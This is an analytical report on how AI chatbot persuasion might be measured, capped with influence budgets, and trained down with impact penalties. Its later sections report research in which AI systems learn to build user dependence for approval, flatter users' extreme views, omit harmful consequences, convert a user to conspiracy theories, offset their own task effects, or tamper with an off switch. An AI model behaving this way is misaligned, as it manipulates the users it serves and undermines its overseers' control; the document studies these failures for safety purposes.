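The clearer problem for chatbots was reaching enough people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so reaching all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Newer models may do somewhat better per conversation. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements in their 2026 experiments, while the 2025 paper had found no clear difference. The total effect would still depend on how many people are willing to talk to a chatbot.

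### The dispute over the 2026 midterms

Simon argues that attention is harder to get than agreement, and expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for evidence of it in the November 2026 US midterm elections and found none.

Campaigns had tried to use AI. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) counted more than 200 AI-made advertisements as of October. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that spending on them had reached $137 million by then, mostly by Republican campaigns. Tadepalli later put the figure at at least $187 million, about 90% of it Republican. If the advertisements had been highly effective, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted,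 but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Chatbots that texted voters also had trouble getting attention. In one campaign that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, contacting a million voters would change about 3,600 answers, even if all 17,000 who replied shifted as much as people in an open conversation. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using such texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

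Tadepalli also points to covert foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This evidence makes a very large effect of AI campaigning unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, because election results are a coarse test. Suppose the AI advertisements gained Republicans 0.2 points, about the national effect of Fox News in 2000. Without them, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.2 points instead of 4, and no analyst could detect that difference from the election result. DellaVigna and Kaplan detected the Fox News effect only by comparing thousands of towns with and without the channel. A test of polling errors also misses anyone who changed their mind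 months earlier, since the polls would already reflect their new views.

Another reason the advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots is that viewers watched them like any other political advertisement and had no conversation with an AI. AI made the videos, which, according to Walker, mostly showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes.

A slant in everyday answers doesn't face the same bottleneck, because the user has already chosen to ask. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning how to influence what chatbots tell voters. The technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, told Marketplace that candidates have "more control than they realize" over what chatbots say about them. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who gained control of a system people already consult could quickly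 run a mass persuasion campaign.

Even with easier access to users, each answer may have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were clearly persuasive when told to argue for a side, but that informational conversations with the same models had no detectable effect. The interval for these conversations was narrow enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Together with the eight-week experiment, this suggests that everyday slant has a small average effect on any one issue.

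The sceptics are therefore probably right that AI campaigning has changed few votes so far. Their evidence is less relevant to a slant in a popular chatbot, where even a small effect could change many people's answers. An effect of 0.3 percentage points would be hard to detect even in an experiment with thousands of participants, but across 100 million users it would change 300,000 answers.

### Comparisons when almost everyone uses AI

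Even a correct estimate of the total effect of all AI systems wouldn't show how much of it each system caused. An auditor who wants to hold one company responsible also needs to estimate what would have happened without that company's chatbot, and this gets harder as AI use spreads.

The Fox News study worked because most towns didn't yet have the channel. Suppose instead that 95% of people in one region use chatbots and 90% in another. If using a chatbot raises support for a tax by 1 point, average support differs between the regions by only 0.05 points. To estimate the effect on users, an auditor has to divide that gap by the 5-point difference in use, which multiplies any error in the gap by 20. If local news raises support by 0.1 points in one of the regions, the estimate is wrong by 2 points.

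Even when almost everyone can get a source, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect by finding something incidental that changes how much people use it. Martin and Yurukoglu used the position of Fox News in channel lists, which varied between cable companies and affected how much people watched it. For chatbots, the assistant installed on a new phone might serve the same purpose. But people who buy different phones also differ in income and age, so a company could provide a better comparison by choosing the default at random. This would measure the effect on people who use whichever assistant they are given, and may not apply to those who look for a particular one.

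### Several chatbots with the same slant

Suppose three chatbots each have a third of the market, and each raises its users' support for the tax by 1 point compared with a search engine. Comparing one chatbot's users with another's gives a difference of zero. Shutting down one chatbot wouldn't change support either if its users moved to the other two. Each company could correctly show that removing its own chatbot would make no difference, although the three together have raised support by 1 point.

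An auditor can avoid this by using the same outside baseline for every company, such as a search engine, and counting the full 1 point for each company's users. The three companies' shares then add up to the whole effect, except that people who use more than one chatbot would be counted in full by each company. The auditor could instead divide each such person's shift in proportion to the number of conversations they had about the issue with each chatbot. Other rules for dividing responsibility, such as counting only the first chatbot a person consulted, would give different shares.

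The auditor should also report how much the total effect would change if only one company changed its chatbot. This change can be zero even when the company's share of the total is large, in which case a regulator might achieve very little by limiting that company alone.

### Events that move opinion at the same time

News can move opinion much further than a chatbot does. If support for bank regulation rises by 4 points in the month after a chatbot update, and a large bank fails that month, the rise shows almost nothing about the update's effect. Comparing heavy and light users doesn't solve the problem, because heavy users may also follow the news more closely. If the bank's failure raises support by 5 points among heavy users and 3 points among light users, the comparison shows a 2-point effect even if the chatbot had none.

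Random assignment deals with this, since the news reaches both groups. Where it isn't possible, an auditor can copy DellaVigna and Kaplan's check by looking for differences between the groups before the update. The auditor can also compare the groups on issues where the chatbot's answers didn't change. If heavy users' views shifted more on those issues too, something other than the update was probably responsible.

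Events can also change the chatbot's influence. After the bank fails, more people ask about regulation, so exposure rises, and the chatbot's answers repeat what politicians and newspapers are saying. If a campaign has filled the web with its account of the failure and the chatbot repeats it, both contribute to the change in opinion. Comparing the chatbot with search counts only the part of the campaign's effect that people wouldn't have picked up from a search engine. Comparing it with no research at all counts everything the chatbot passed on, including accurate news that nobody would want it to leave out.

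## Setting a limit on total influence

An estimate of a chatbot's total influence can't show whether that influence is too large until someone chooses a maximum, called the influence budget. Some researchers use "influence budget" in almost the opposite sense. In *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025), it is the amount of persuasion that a competitor can distribute across a social network, and the goal is to distribute it well. Most formal proposals for a maximum protect one person at a time, so they need some changes to protect a population.

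### Limiting how far one person moves

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should limit this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their Constraint 5.3, which they call bounded influence, compares a person's path under the AI system with the path the same person would follow under a reference system:

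Δ(*t*) = distance between E[θ(*t*)] under π and E[θ(*t*)] under π₀

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step

- θ(*t*) is the person's preferences at step *t*.
- π is the AI system's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions, and π₀ is the reference policy, or baseline.
- E[θ(*t*)] is the average of θ(*t*) over all the ways the interaction could go under a policy.
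- Δ(*t*) is the gap between the two paths at step *t*, and *T* is the last step.
- *B* is the influence budget, the maximum for the sum of the gaps.
- δₘₐₓ is the maximum for the gap at any one step.

Suppose θ is someone's support for the tax, each step is a month, and support would have stayed at 50 under the baseline. With the chatbot, it rises to 51, then to 52, and stays there. The gaps are 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. If *B* is 10, the total reaches 9 in the fifth month and exceeds the limit in the sixth, although the chatbot stopped raising support after the second. If the gap had halved every month after its peak, the total would never have passed 5. The total therefore depends on how long a change lasts as well as on its size.

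Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the size of the gap, although they describe δₘₐₓ as a limit on the speed of change. If δₘₐₓ is 2, a chatbot could move someone 2 points in a single month without exceeding the limit, while a drift of 0.1 points a month would exceed it in the 21st month. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap the change in the gap from one step to the next.

The formula also averages over possible conversations before it measures the distance. A chatbot that was equally likely to move someone up or down by 10 points would have a gap of zero. Measuring the distance for each possible conversation before averaging would detect these shifts.

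The harder problem is that nobody can observe this gap for any one person, and a randomised trial gives only the group average. Kanwal and Tran leave open the values of *B* and δₘₐₓ, the distance measure and the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline for an AI teacher than minimal intervention.

### Limiting how much a person relies on advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, limits a different quantity, the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. If this reliance, ε, is 0.3, the person does what the AI advises 30% of the time and what they would have done anyway the other 70%. Reliance changes with every message:

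next ε = (1 − *d*) × ε + *h* × (1 − ε)

Here *d* is the share of reliance that fades each round, and *h* is how strongly the message builds it. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high *h*. Suppose *h* is 0.05, *d* is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. After one message ε is 0.05, after ten it is 0.37, and after thirty it is 0.63. It settles at *h* / (*h* + *d*), or about 0.71, where each round's gain equals the amount that fades.

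This is why a limit that a regulator checks only at launch can fail. Suppose the regulator tests the chatbot on new users, finds that ε is 0.05, and certifies that no message can change more than 5% of a person's behaviour. Thirty messages later, a single message can change 63% of that person's behaviour. Checking each message against the user's current reliance doesn't help either. Someone who follows 63% of the advice can't change more than 63% of their behaviour because of it, so every message passes automatically. Oberman proves that the launch figure alone can't guarantee any useful limit on what the person eventually loses, because the loss also depends on how long the relationship lasts.

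An AI that learns from users' approval may have a reason to build reliance, since people who defer to it may rate the same answer more highly. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units because it is slightly less useful. If the AI sends it at the start of a session, it adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Over a 15-round session, the later gains add up to 0.097, so the AI gets the most approval by never building reliance. Over 16 rounds they add up to 0.102, so building reliance raises total approval. The exact switching point depends on numbers that Oberman chose for illustration, but the example shows that the same system with the same reward can behave well in short tests and badly in longer use.

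Oberman compares two safeguards that continue after launch. One is a cap that keeps ε below a set level at all times, whatever happens in the conversation. This limits what the person can lose through future advice, although the general guarantee is weak in long relationships. If each round counts 5% less than the last, the guarantee is informative only for a cap below 5%. If the cap leaves room for ε to grow, the AI also still has an incentive to build reliance up to that level.

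A memory reset returns ε to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, building reliance is no longer worthwhile for the system. But a reset doesn't limit reliance within a session. With *h* at 0.05 and no fading, reliance could still reach 0.51 by the last round of a 15-round session.

Neither safeguard recovers what the person has already lost. Suppose an AI keeps pushing someone towards a bad decision that they can't reverse, and a cap holds reliance at 10%. After 20 rounds, the chance that they have not made the decision is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset erases memories that make the assistant more useful.

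Oberman's results cover only reliance. The paper leaves changes in people's preferences to future work, and describes its guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". A driver can follow a chatbot's directions every day without changing any political opinion, so capping reliance doesn't cap changes in belief. But the argument about launch tests also applies to belief. If people come to trust a chatbot more, the same slant may change their beliefs more, and a persuasion test on new users would miss the increase.

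### From one person to a population

Suppose a chatbot is not allowed to move anyone's view by more than 2 points. All 10 million adults in the invented country use it, and it moves each of them 2 points towards the tax. It has stayed within the cap for every user, but average support has risen by 2 points. With the bell-shaped curve used earlier, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to 53.2%. Shifts in random directions would have cancelled out, but a per-person cap allows both equally.

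Lowering the per-person cap to 0.1 points would protect the population, but it would also forbid almost any conversation that changes someone's mind. A population limit alone could allow large shifts in a small group. An average shift of 0.1 points across 10 million people is 1 million person-points, the same total as if the chatbot moved 20,000 people by 50 points each. A complete rule therefore needs both limits, and the per-person limit can be fairly loose.

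For one issue, a population budget can take this form:

*S*(*t*) = sum over all users of (*yᵢ*(*t*) − *bᵢ*(*t*))

−*B* ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *B* at every measurement date *t* in the period

*yᵢ* is what person *i* believes after using the system, and *bᵢ* is what they would have believed under the baseline. The sum has to cover non-users too if it is to include spillover. An auditor can estimate *S* without knowing any individual's *bᵢ*, because *S* is the number of people multiplied by their average shift, and a randomised trial can estimate that average. In this respect, a population budget is easier to check than a per-person one.

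The sum has to use the difference from the baseline, because opinion also changes for other reasons. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) reports simulations in which language models played the members of a population. Even when nobody was campaigning, their opinions on eight claims drifted by an amount that depended on the topic, and the variety of views always fell. An auditor who attributed the whole change in opinion to a campaign would have counted this drift as part of the campaign's influence.

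The result also depends on how the budget treats time. The table shows three ways to count a chatbot's influence on one user over a year, if it pushes the user by 0.5 points every month.

| Method of counting | Half of a shift remains after a month | 90% of a shift remains after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the monthly pushes | 6 | 6 |
| Measure the shift at the end of the year | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Add up the shift at the end of every month | 11.0 | 27.7 |

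Adding up the pushes ignores how long their effects last. Measuring only in December would let a company slant its answers before a spring election and stop in June, by which time the slant has affected the vote and the shift has begun to fade. Kanwal and Tran use the last method, which suits a regulator who thinks a lasting shift is worse than a brief one. The formula for *S*(*t*) takes a simpler approach and applies the same ceiling at every measurement, so a company can't make up for a shift in the spring by slanting its answers the other way in the autumn. The baseline should also stay fixed when a new period begins, or each year's permitted shift will add to the previous year's.

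### Proposals for social media feeds

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2022) contains the nearest earlier proposal to a population budget. An auditor compares the feed each user sees with the feed the platform would have chosen if it had considered only that user's interests. The auditor then averages the differences over all users and tests whether the average is below one threshold or above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds covers averages too close to the limit to judge reliably from a sample.

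The measure compares feeds rather than beliefs, so the auditor needs no surveys, but a large difference between feeds may change few minds. It also doesn't capture the direction of the difference, so a platform that shows everyone extra posts in favour of a tax can get the same score as one that shows half its users extra posts in favour and the other half extra posts against.

Two other proposals protect the most easily influenced user instead of the average one. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) have an auditor run a platform's algorithm on pairs of imaginary users who differ in one respect, such as their politics. The platform passes if nobody could confidently tell from a user's later decisions which of the two feeds that user had seen. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen and Mądry (2023) require a feed to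 contain similar information to a baseline feed, such as one that shows posts in chronological order. They find that this requirement need not greatly reduce the platform's performance.

Huleihel and Refael object that fake accounts could distort a test based on the most gullible user, and that a test based on an imaginary user could cause false alarms because that user may be unrealistically gullible. They also argue that such a strict standard leaves nobody free to change their mind gradually. But their own measure is an average, so a difference of 1% could mean that every user's feed was slightly different or that 1% of users got a completely different feed.

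Protecting the most gullible user doesn't protect the population, because a shift too small to detect in any one person's decisions can still move a million people in the same direction. Chatbots have no equivalent of a chronological feed to use as a baseline, so an auditor would have to choose one, such as search results or a fixed set of reference answers.

### Choosing the size of the budget

The right limit depends on how much influence people are willing to accept, so no experiment can determine it. One starting point is the effect on votes. Suppose the country decides that chatbots together should not move opinion on any issue by more than 0.2 percentage points, the upper estimate of Fox News's national effect in 2000. Near the middle of the bell-shaped curve, 1 point on the scale corresponds to about 1.6 percentage points, so the limit is an average of 0.125 points per person, or 1.25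 million person-points in total. This limit isn't especially strict, because Fox News's effect was probably large enough to decide the 2000 election.

The limit also has to be large enough to measure. If 2 million people use chatbots and there is no spillover, a limit of 0.125 points averaged across the country allows 0.625 points per user. Under the earlier assumptions, a trial needs about 4,800 people in each group to detect an effect of that size. If all 10 million adults use chatbots, the limit is 0.125 points per user, and the trial needs about 119,000 people in each group. The same population limit becomes much harder to check as more people use AI.

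Third, influence may become self-sustaining. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes simulations of 200 people discussing abortion, with AI agents arguing against the majority view. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Past a certain point, the beliefs that the agents had induced sustained themselves. A regulator could try to set the budget well below such a threshold. However, the simulated people have the biases of the model that simulates them. Nobody knows whether a real population has such a threshold or where it would be, so the simulation is a reason for caution but can't be used to set a specific budget.

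The exact limit is arbitrary, since nothing above explains why it should be 0.2 percentage points and not 0.1 or 0.3. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they are still useful because drivers know them in advance and they apply to everyone. Without a number, each company decides for itself how much influence is acceptable, and outsiders have no agreed standard by which to dispute the decision.

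The objection is stronger when the limit is more precise than the measurement. In the tax example, a direct effect of 0.08 points could become a total of 0.10 to 0.40 points, depending on how much people influence one another. Whether the chatbot passed a limit of 0.125 points on the total would therefore depend on what the auditor assumed about that influence. It would be better to limit direct influence, which a trial can measure, and set that limit lower to leave room for spillover. If the regulator assumes that conversations between people double the effect, the limit on direct influence would be about 0.06 points. Publishing the assumption would let others challenge it.

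### Limits on capacity and spending

Some limits don't require measuring changes in belief. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters vote differently than they would if reporting were unbiased, and derives an upper bound for it. The calculation starts with each source's share of voters' attention. Someone who follows four news sources gives each a share of one quarter, and a source's overall share, *a*, is the average over all voters.

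In the worst case, the source persuades a share *a* of the electorate to vote for its preferred party. An opponent who would have won a share *s* of the votes now gets (1 − *a*) × *s*. Setting this equal to one half shows that the largest winning margin the source could turn into a tie is *a* / (1 − *a*). *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) also gives a version in which only a share *v* of voters take the news at face value, which changes the margin to *va* / (1 − *va*).

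Suppose 40% of voters get political information from a chatbot, and each of them also uses three other sources. The chatbot's attention share is 0.4 × ¼, or 10%, so it could overturn a margin of 11 percentage points if everyone believed it. If only one voter in ten believed it, the margin would be 1 point. Kennedy and Prat applied the method to survey data from more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The largest news organisation had an attention share of about 12% in the average country, and the BBC had 34% in the UK.

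The index would be the same for a perfectly balanced chatbot as for a heavily slanted one, so it can't show how much of its influence budget a company has used. Prat's *Can we measure media power?* presents it as a basis for prudential regulation, which guards against the damage an organisation could do before it does any. For chatbots, the index could help decide which companies need a budget and which of them to audit first.

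Election law limits spending rather than influence. In *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Lin proposes that Canada count the cost of campaign chatbots under its existing spending limits. A chatbot on a party's own website usually doesn't qualify as advertising in Canada, because the party doesn't pay anyone to display it. But the cost of designing and running it can still count as an election expense. Lin notes that Canadian courts have upheld spending limits as a justified way to make elections fairer.

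A spending limit is easier to enforce than a limit on influence itself, because an auditor can check invoices far more easily than beliefs. However, the same money buys more influence as models become cheaper and more persuasive. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, $1 million would change roughly 13,500 to 21,000 votes. If the cost per conversation halved, the same budget would change twice as many. A spending limit also doesn't cover slant in a public chatbot's ordinary answers, because no campaign has paid for it.

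### Dividing the budget among issues and companies

Each issue needs its own limit, or a company could use its whole allowance on one referendum. Someone other than the company should draw up the list of issues, because the company could get ten allowances by splitting one issue, such as a tax, into ten narrower questions.

Separate limits on each issue still permit a consistent political slant. Suppose a chatbot moves average opinion by the full 0.125 points allowed on each of 30 issues. If the directions are random, the average position across issues typically moves by 0.125 / √30, or about 0.02 points. If every shift favours the same political side, it moves by 0.125 points. An additional limit of 0.05 points on the average across issues would allow the random shifts but rule out the one-sided ones.

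The regulator then has to divide each issue's budget among companies. The table divides 1.25 million person-points among three companies whose users don't overlap.

| Company | Users | Points per user if each company gets a third | Points per user if shares follow user numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500,000 | 0.28 | 0.625 |
| B | 400,000 | 1.04 | 0.625 |
| C | 100,000 | 4.17 | 0.625 |

If every company gets an equal share of the limit, the smallest can move its users 15 times as far as the largest can move its own, and a company can gain a second share by splitting its chatbot into two brands. Dividing the limit in proportion to user numbers avoids both problems. In Prat's index, however, power grows faster than attention. A source with a 10% attention share could overturn a margin of 11 points, and one with 30% could overturn 43, so a regulator worried about concentration could allow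 fewer points per user as a company grows.

If every company stays within its share, the total stays within the budget whichever way the companies lean. This may restrict two companies whose slants cancel out, but that seems reasonable, since either could change its model or lose its users to the other.

### Corrections of false beliefs

Suppose a chatbot lowers belief in a false claim about a vaccine by 5 points among 1 million users. That is 5 million person-points, four times the budget in the example, yet most people would want the chatbot to do it. As argued earlier, the limit should apply to questions of value and not to questions with well-established answers. Kanwal and Tran make a similar distinction. Their bounded-influence rule covers preferences, while a separate rule covers errors in the factual beliefs behind those preferences. A system may reduce these errors without limit,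 but they should not be expected to grow. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

The exemption should depend on whether people's beliefs become more accurate, not on whether the chatbot's sentences are true. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model told to argue truthfully could still promote conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts. An exemption for true statements would leave that influence uncounted.

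Correcting a fact can also change someone's view of a policy. An auditor can allow for this by using an accurate fact sheet as the baseline. Suppose a fact sheet about the vaccine raises support for funding it by 2 points, and a conversation with the chatbot raises support by 2.5. The auditor would count only the extra 0.5 points toward the chatbot's limit. But someone has to choose what goes on the fact sheet, and a slanted selection would hide the same slant in the chatbot. Having people from both sides of the issue agree on the contents in advance would reduce this risk.

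### Equal and opposite manipulation

A cap on net change has a loophole. If a chatbot moves 5 million supporters of the tax up by 2 points and 5 million opponents down by 2, *S* is zero and the company has used none of its budget, even though the two sides are now 4 points further apart.

The simplest remedy is a separate limit for each side, based on what people believed beforehand. Here the supporters' total is +10 million person-points and the opponents' is −10 million, so both would far exceed any share of the 1.25 million. A company could still move younger supporters one way and older supporters the other, and the shifts could cancel out in the supporters' total. Testing more subgroups takes more people. With 4,800 people in each trial group, testing ten subgroups separately would take 96,000 people, because each subgroup also needs a control group.

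Checking the chatbot's answers as well would make this kind of targeting harder to hide. Huleihel and Refael's measure ignores the direction of a push, so it detects pushes in opposite directions. An auditor can adapt it by comparing the slant of the answers a chatbot gives different kinds of people. This takes far fewer participants than detecting small changes in belief. Some differences will be harmless, such as a simpler explanation for a beginner, so a large difference would be a reason to run a trial on those groups.

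Even with limits for every group, a company could deceive a few thousand people and stay well within its budget, because the shifts in their beliefs would be tiny compared with the total. Rules against deception therefore have to apply to every conversation, however much of the budget remains.

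## Training a model to keep its influence small

A company with an influence budget can try to train its chatbot to stay within it, instead of waiting for an audit to find that the chatbot has gone over. Developers already train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a reply, a scoring system gives the reply a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. An impact penalty lowers the reward for changing something that the system should leave alone:

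adjusted reward = reward − *L* × distance between the state reached and a baseline state

For a chatbot, the state could be what the user believes after the conversation, and the baseline could be what they would have believed without it. The weight *L* is how much reward the developer will give up to avoid one unit of change.

Suppose a user asks about the tax and the chatbot could give three replies. A second model predicts how many points each reply would move the user's support. The last three columns show the adjusted reward for different values of *L*.

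| Reply | Reward | Predicted shift | *L* = 0.1 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.4 | −5.0 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Empty | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The balanced reply scores higher than the persuasive one when 0.9 − 0.1*L* > 1.0 − 0.6*L*, which means *L* > 0.2. It scores higher than the empty reply when 0.9 − 0.1*L* > 0.2, which means *L* < 7. The model learns to persuade if the weight *L* is below 0.2 and to tell users nothing if it is above 7.

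The useful range of *L* can be much narrower. On a question where even a balanced reply moves people, that reply might score 0.8 and shift the user by 0.4 points. It then has the highest net score only if *L* is between 1 and 1.5. A developer who started with *L* at 7 and kept halving it would skip this range, and the model would switch from the empty reply to the persuasive one when *L* fell from 1.75 to 0.875. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps can cause such a jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

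Even with a penalty, the model can still cause a large shift if the reply earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. To turn the penalty into a limit, the developer has to adjust *L* until the resulting shift is within the budget.

### How researchers measured impact

Impact penalties come from research on robots and game-playing programs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the quickest route. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but couldn't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact. They warned that the result could depend heavily on how the designer represents the environment, since a spinning fan can be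 described as a constant feature of the room or as constantly changing. A penalty on changing public opinion would similarly depend on the number chosen to summarise that opinion.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by how many options an action removes:

distance = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

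*R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the system can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the system can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has 20 possible arrangements, and a robot that did nothing could still reach all of them. If the robot pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only 12, the distance is 8/20, or 0.4. If it pushes the box somewhere else and can still reach 19, the distance is 0.05. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred.

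Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the system could achieve a set of extra goals:

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *L* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the system could collect for extra goal *i* after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 5 if the system does nothing. If an action changes these values to 7 and 6, the penalty is *L* × (3 + 1)/15, or about 0.27*L*. In small grid-based games, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could make the system avoid side effects that nobody had listed.

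The formula penalises gains as well as losses in a system's ability to achieve its goals, because disabling its own off switch would increase that ability. A similar penalty for chatbots might be larger for leaving someone unwilling to hear the other side than for moving their opinion by a few points. But the developer would need a good model of how people change their minds, which the grid games didn't require.

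### Three baselines and how each fails

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is how things were when the system was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a game where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with two of their three distance measures, the system took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A chatbot with this baseline would have an incentive to talk people out of what they had learned from the news.

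The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the system had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system leaves it alone. However, in another game the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so the system is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. With several of the distance measures, the system took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back.

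Lindner and colleagues call it undesirable offsetting when a system undoes the useful effect of its task. For example, a chatbot could earn a reward for correcting a user's false belief about a vaccine, then lead the user back to that belief to reduce its penalty.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system receives one penalty for moving the vase, and putting it back doesn't remove that penalty. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase breaks only later, when the baseline already includes the breakage. Designers can correct for this by simulating what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. One version of Turner and colleagues' system looked only one step ahead, and it failed a test of whether it would leave its off switch alone.

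The stepwise baseline also discourages some offsetting that people would want. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a system opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the system closes the door. The system is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing it. The problem is worse for a chatbot that has just given a one-sided answer. A follow-up that moved the user back toward their earlier view would count as a second change, so the chatbot would score better by leaving the first answer uncorrected.

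This baseline also does not limit slow drift, because it measures each push from a point that already includes the earlier ones. A yearly comparison with last year's model has the same problem.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a driving system that stops acting on a motorway will probably crash. A chatbot that says nothing when someone asks how to register to vote could keep them from voting, so accurate reference answers are a safer baseline than silence.

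Even a good baseline doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose control system is penalised for the weight of the plant's waste. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Similarly, a penalty on all changes in belief could favour a reply that misleads someone slightly over one that corrects a serious error.

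### How training can reward influence

Users rate chatbots, so a chatbot that changes a user's mind may also change the ratings it gets, whereas a vase can't change the robot's reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this can reward a system for influencing its users. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one lowers the system's reward by 100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one raises the reward by 100. The system's total reward is zero after two rounds and positive after three. Training it to maximise Bob's total ratings over three or more rounds therefore teaches it to convert him.

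Shorter training periods don't always help. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's ratings immediately, but the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can also reward influence, because people compare a chatbot's replies after reading them, when the replies may already have flattered or persuaded them.

They then compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Every rule either rewarded influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. Serving only Bob's initial preferences, for example, would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. A stricter rule required preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the examples, the system could satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. The examples are small mathematical models,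 so they prove that these failures can happen but don't show how common the failures are.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such failures in a real language model with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme. When simulated users were considering something harmful, it learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made them more likely to do it.

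### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty on shifts in preferences themselves, again with simulated users. A real recommender can't observe preferences, so they trained a model on 10,000 ten-step histories to infer them from users' choices. Their baseline was the preferences people would have developed if the recommendations were random, which approximates having no recommender.

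The penalised recommender earned reward for choosing items that suited the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have had under the baseline. The table compares it with a recommender that served only current preferences. Both trained directly on the simulated users.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
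| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender pushed users towards preferences that made their choices easier to predict. Users liked what they got, but would have found it worthless before their preferences changed. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30% (the first row). Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement might consider it large.

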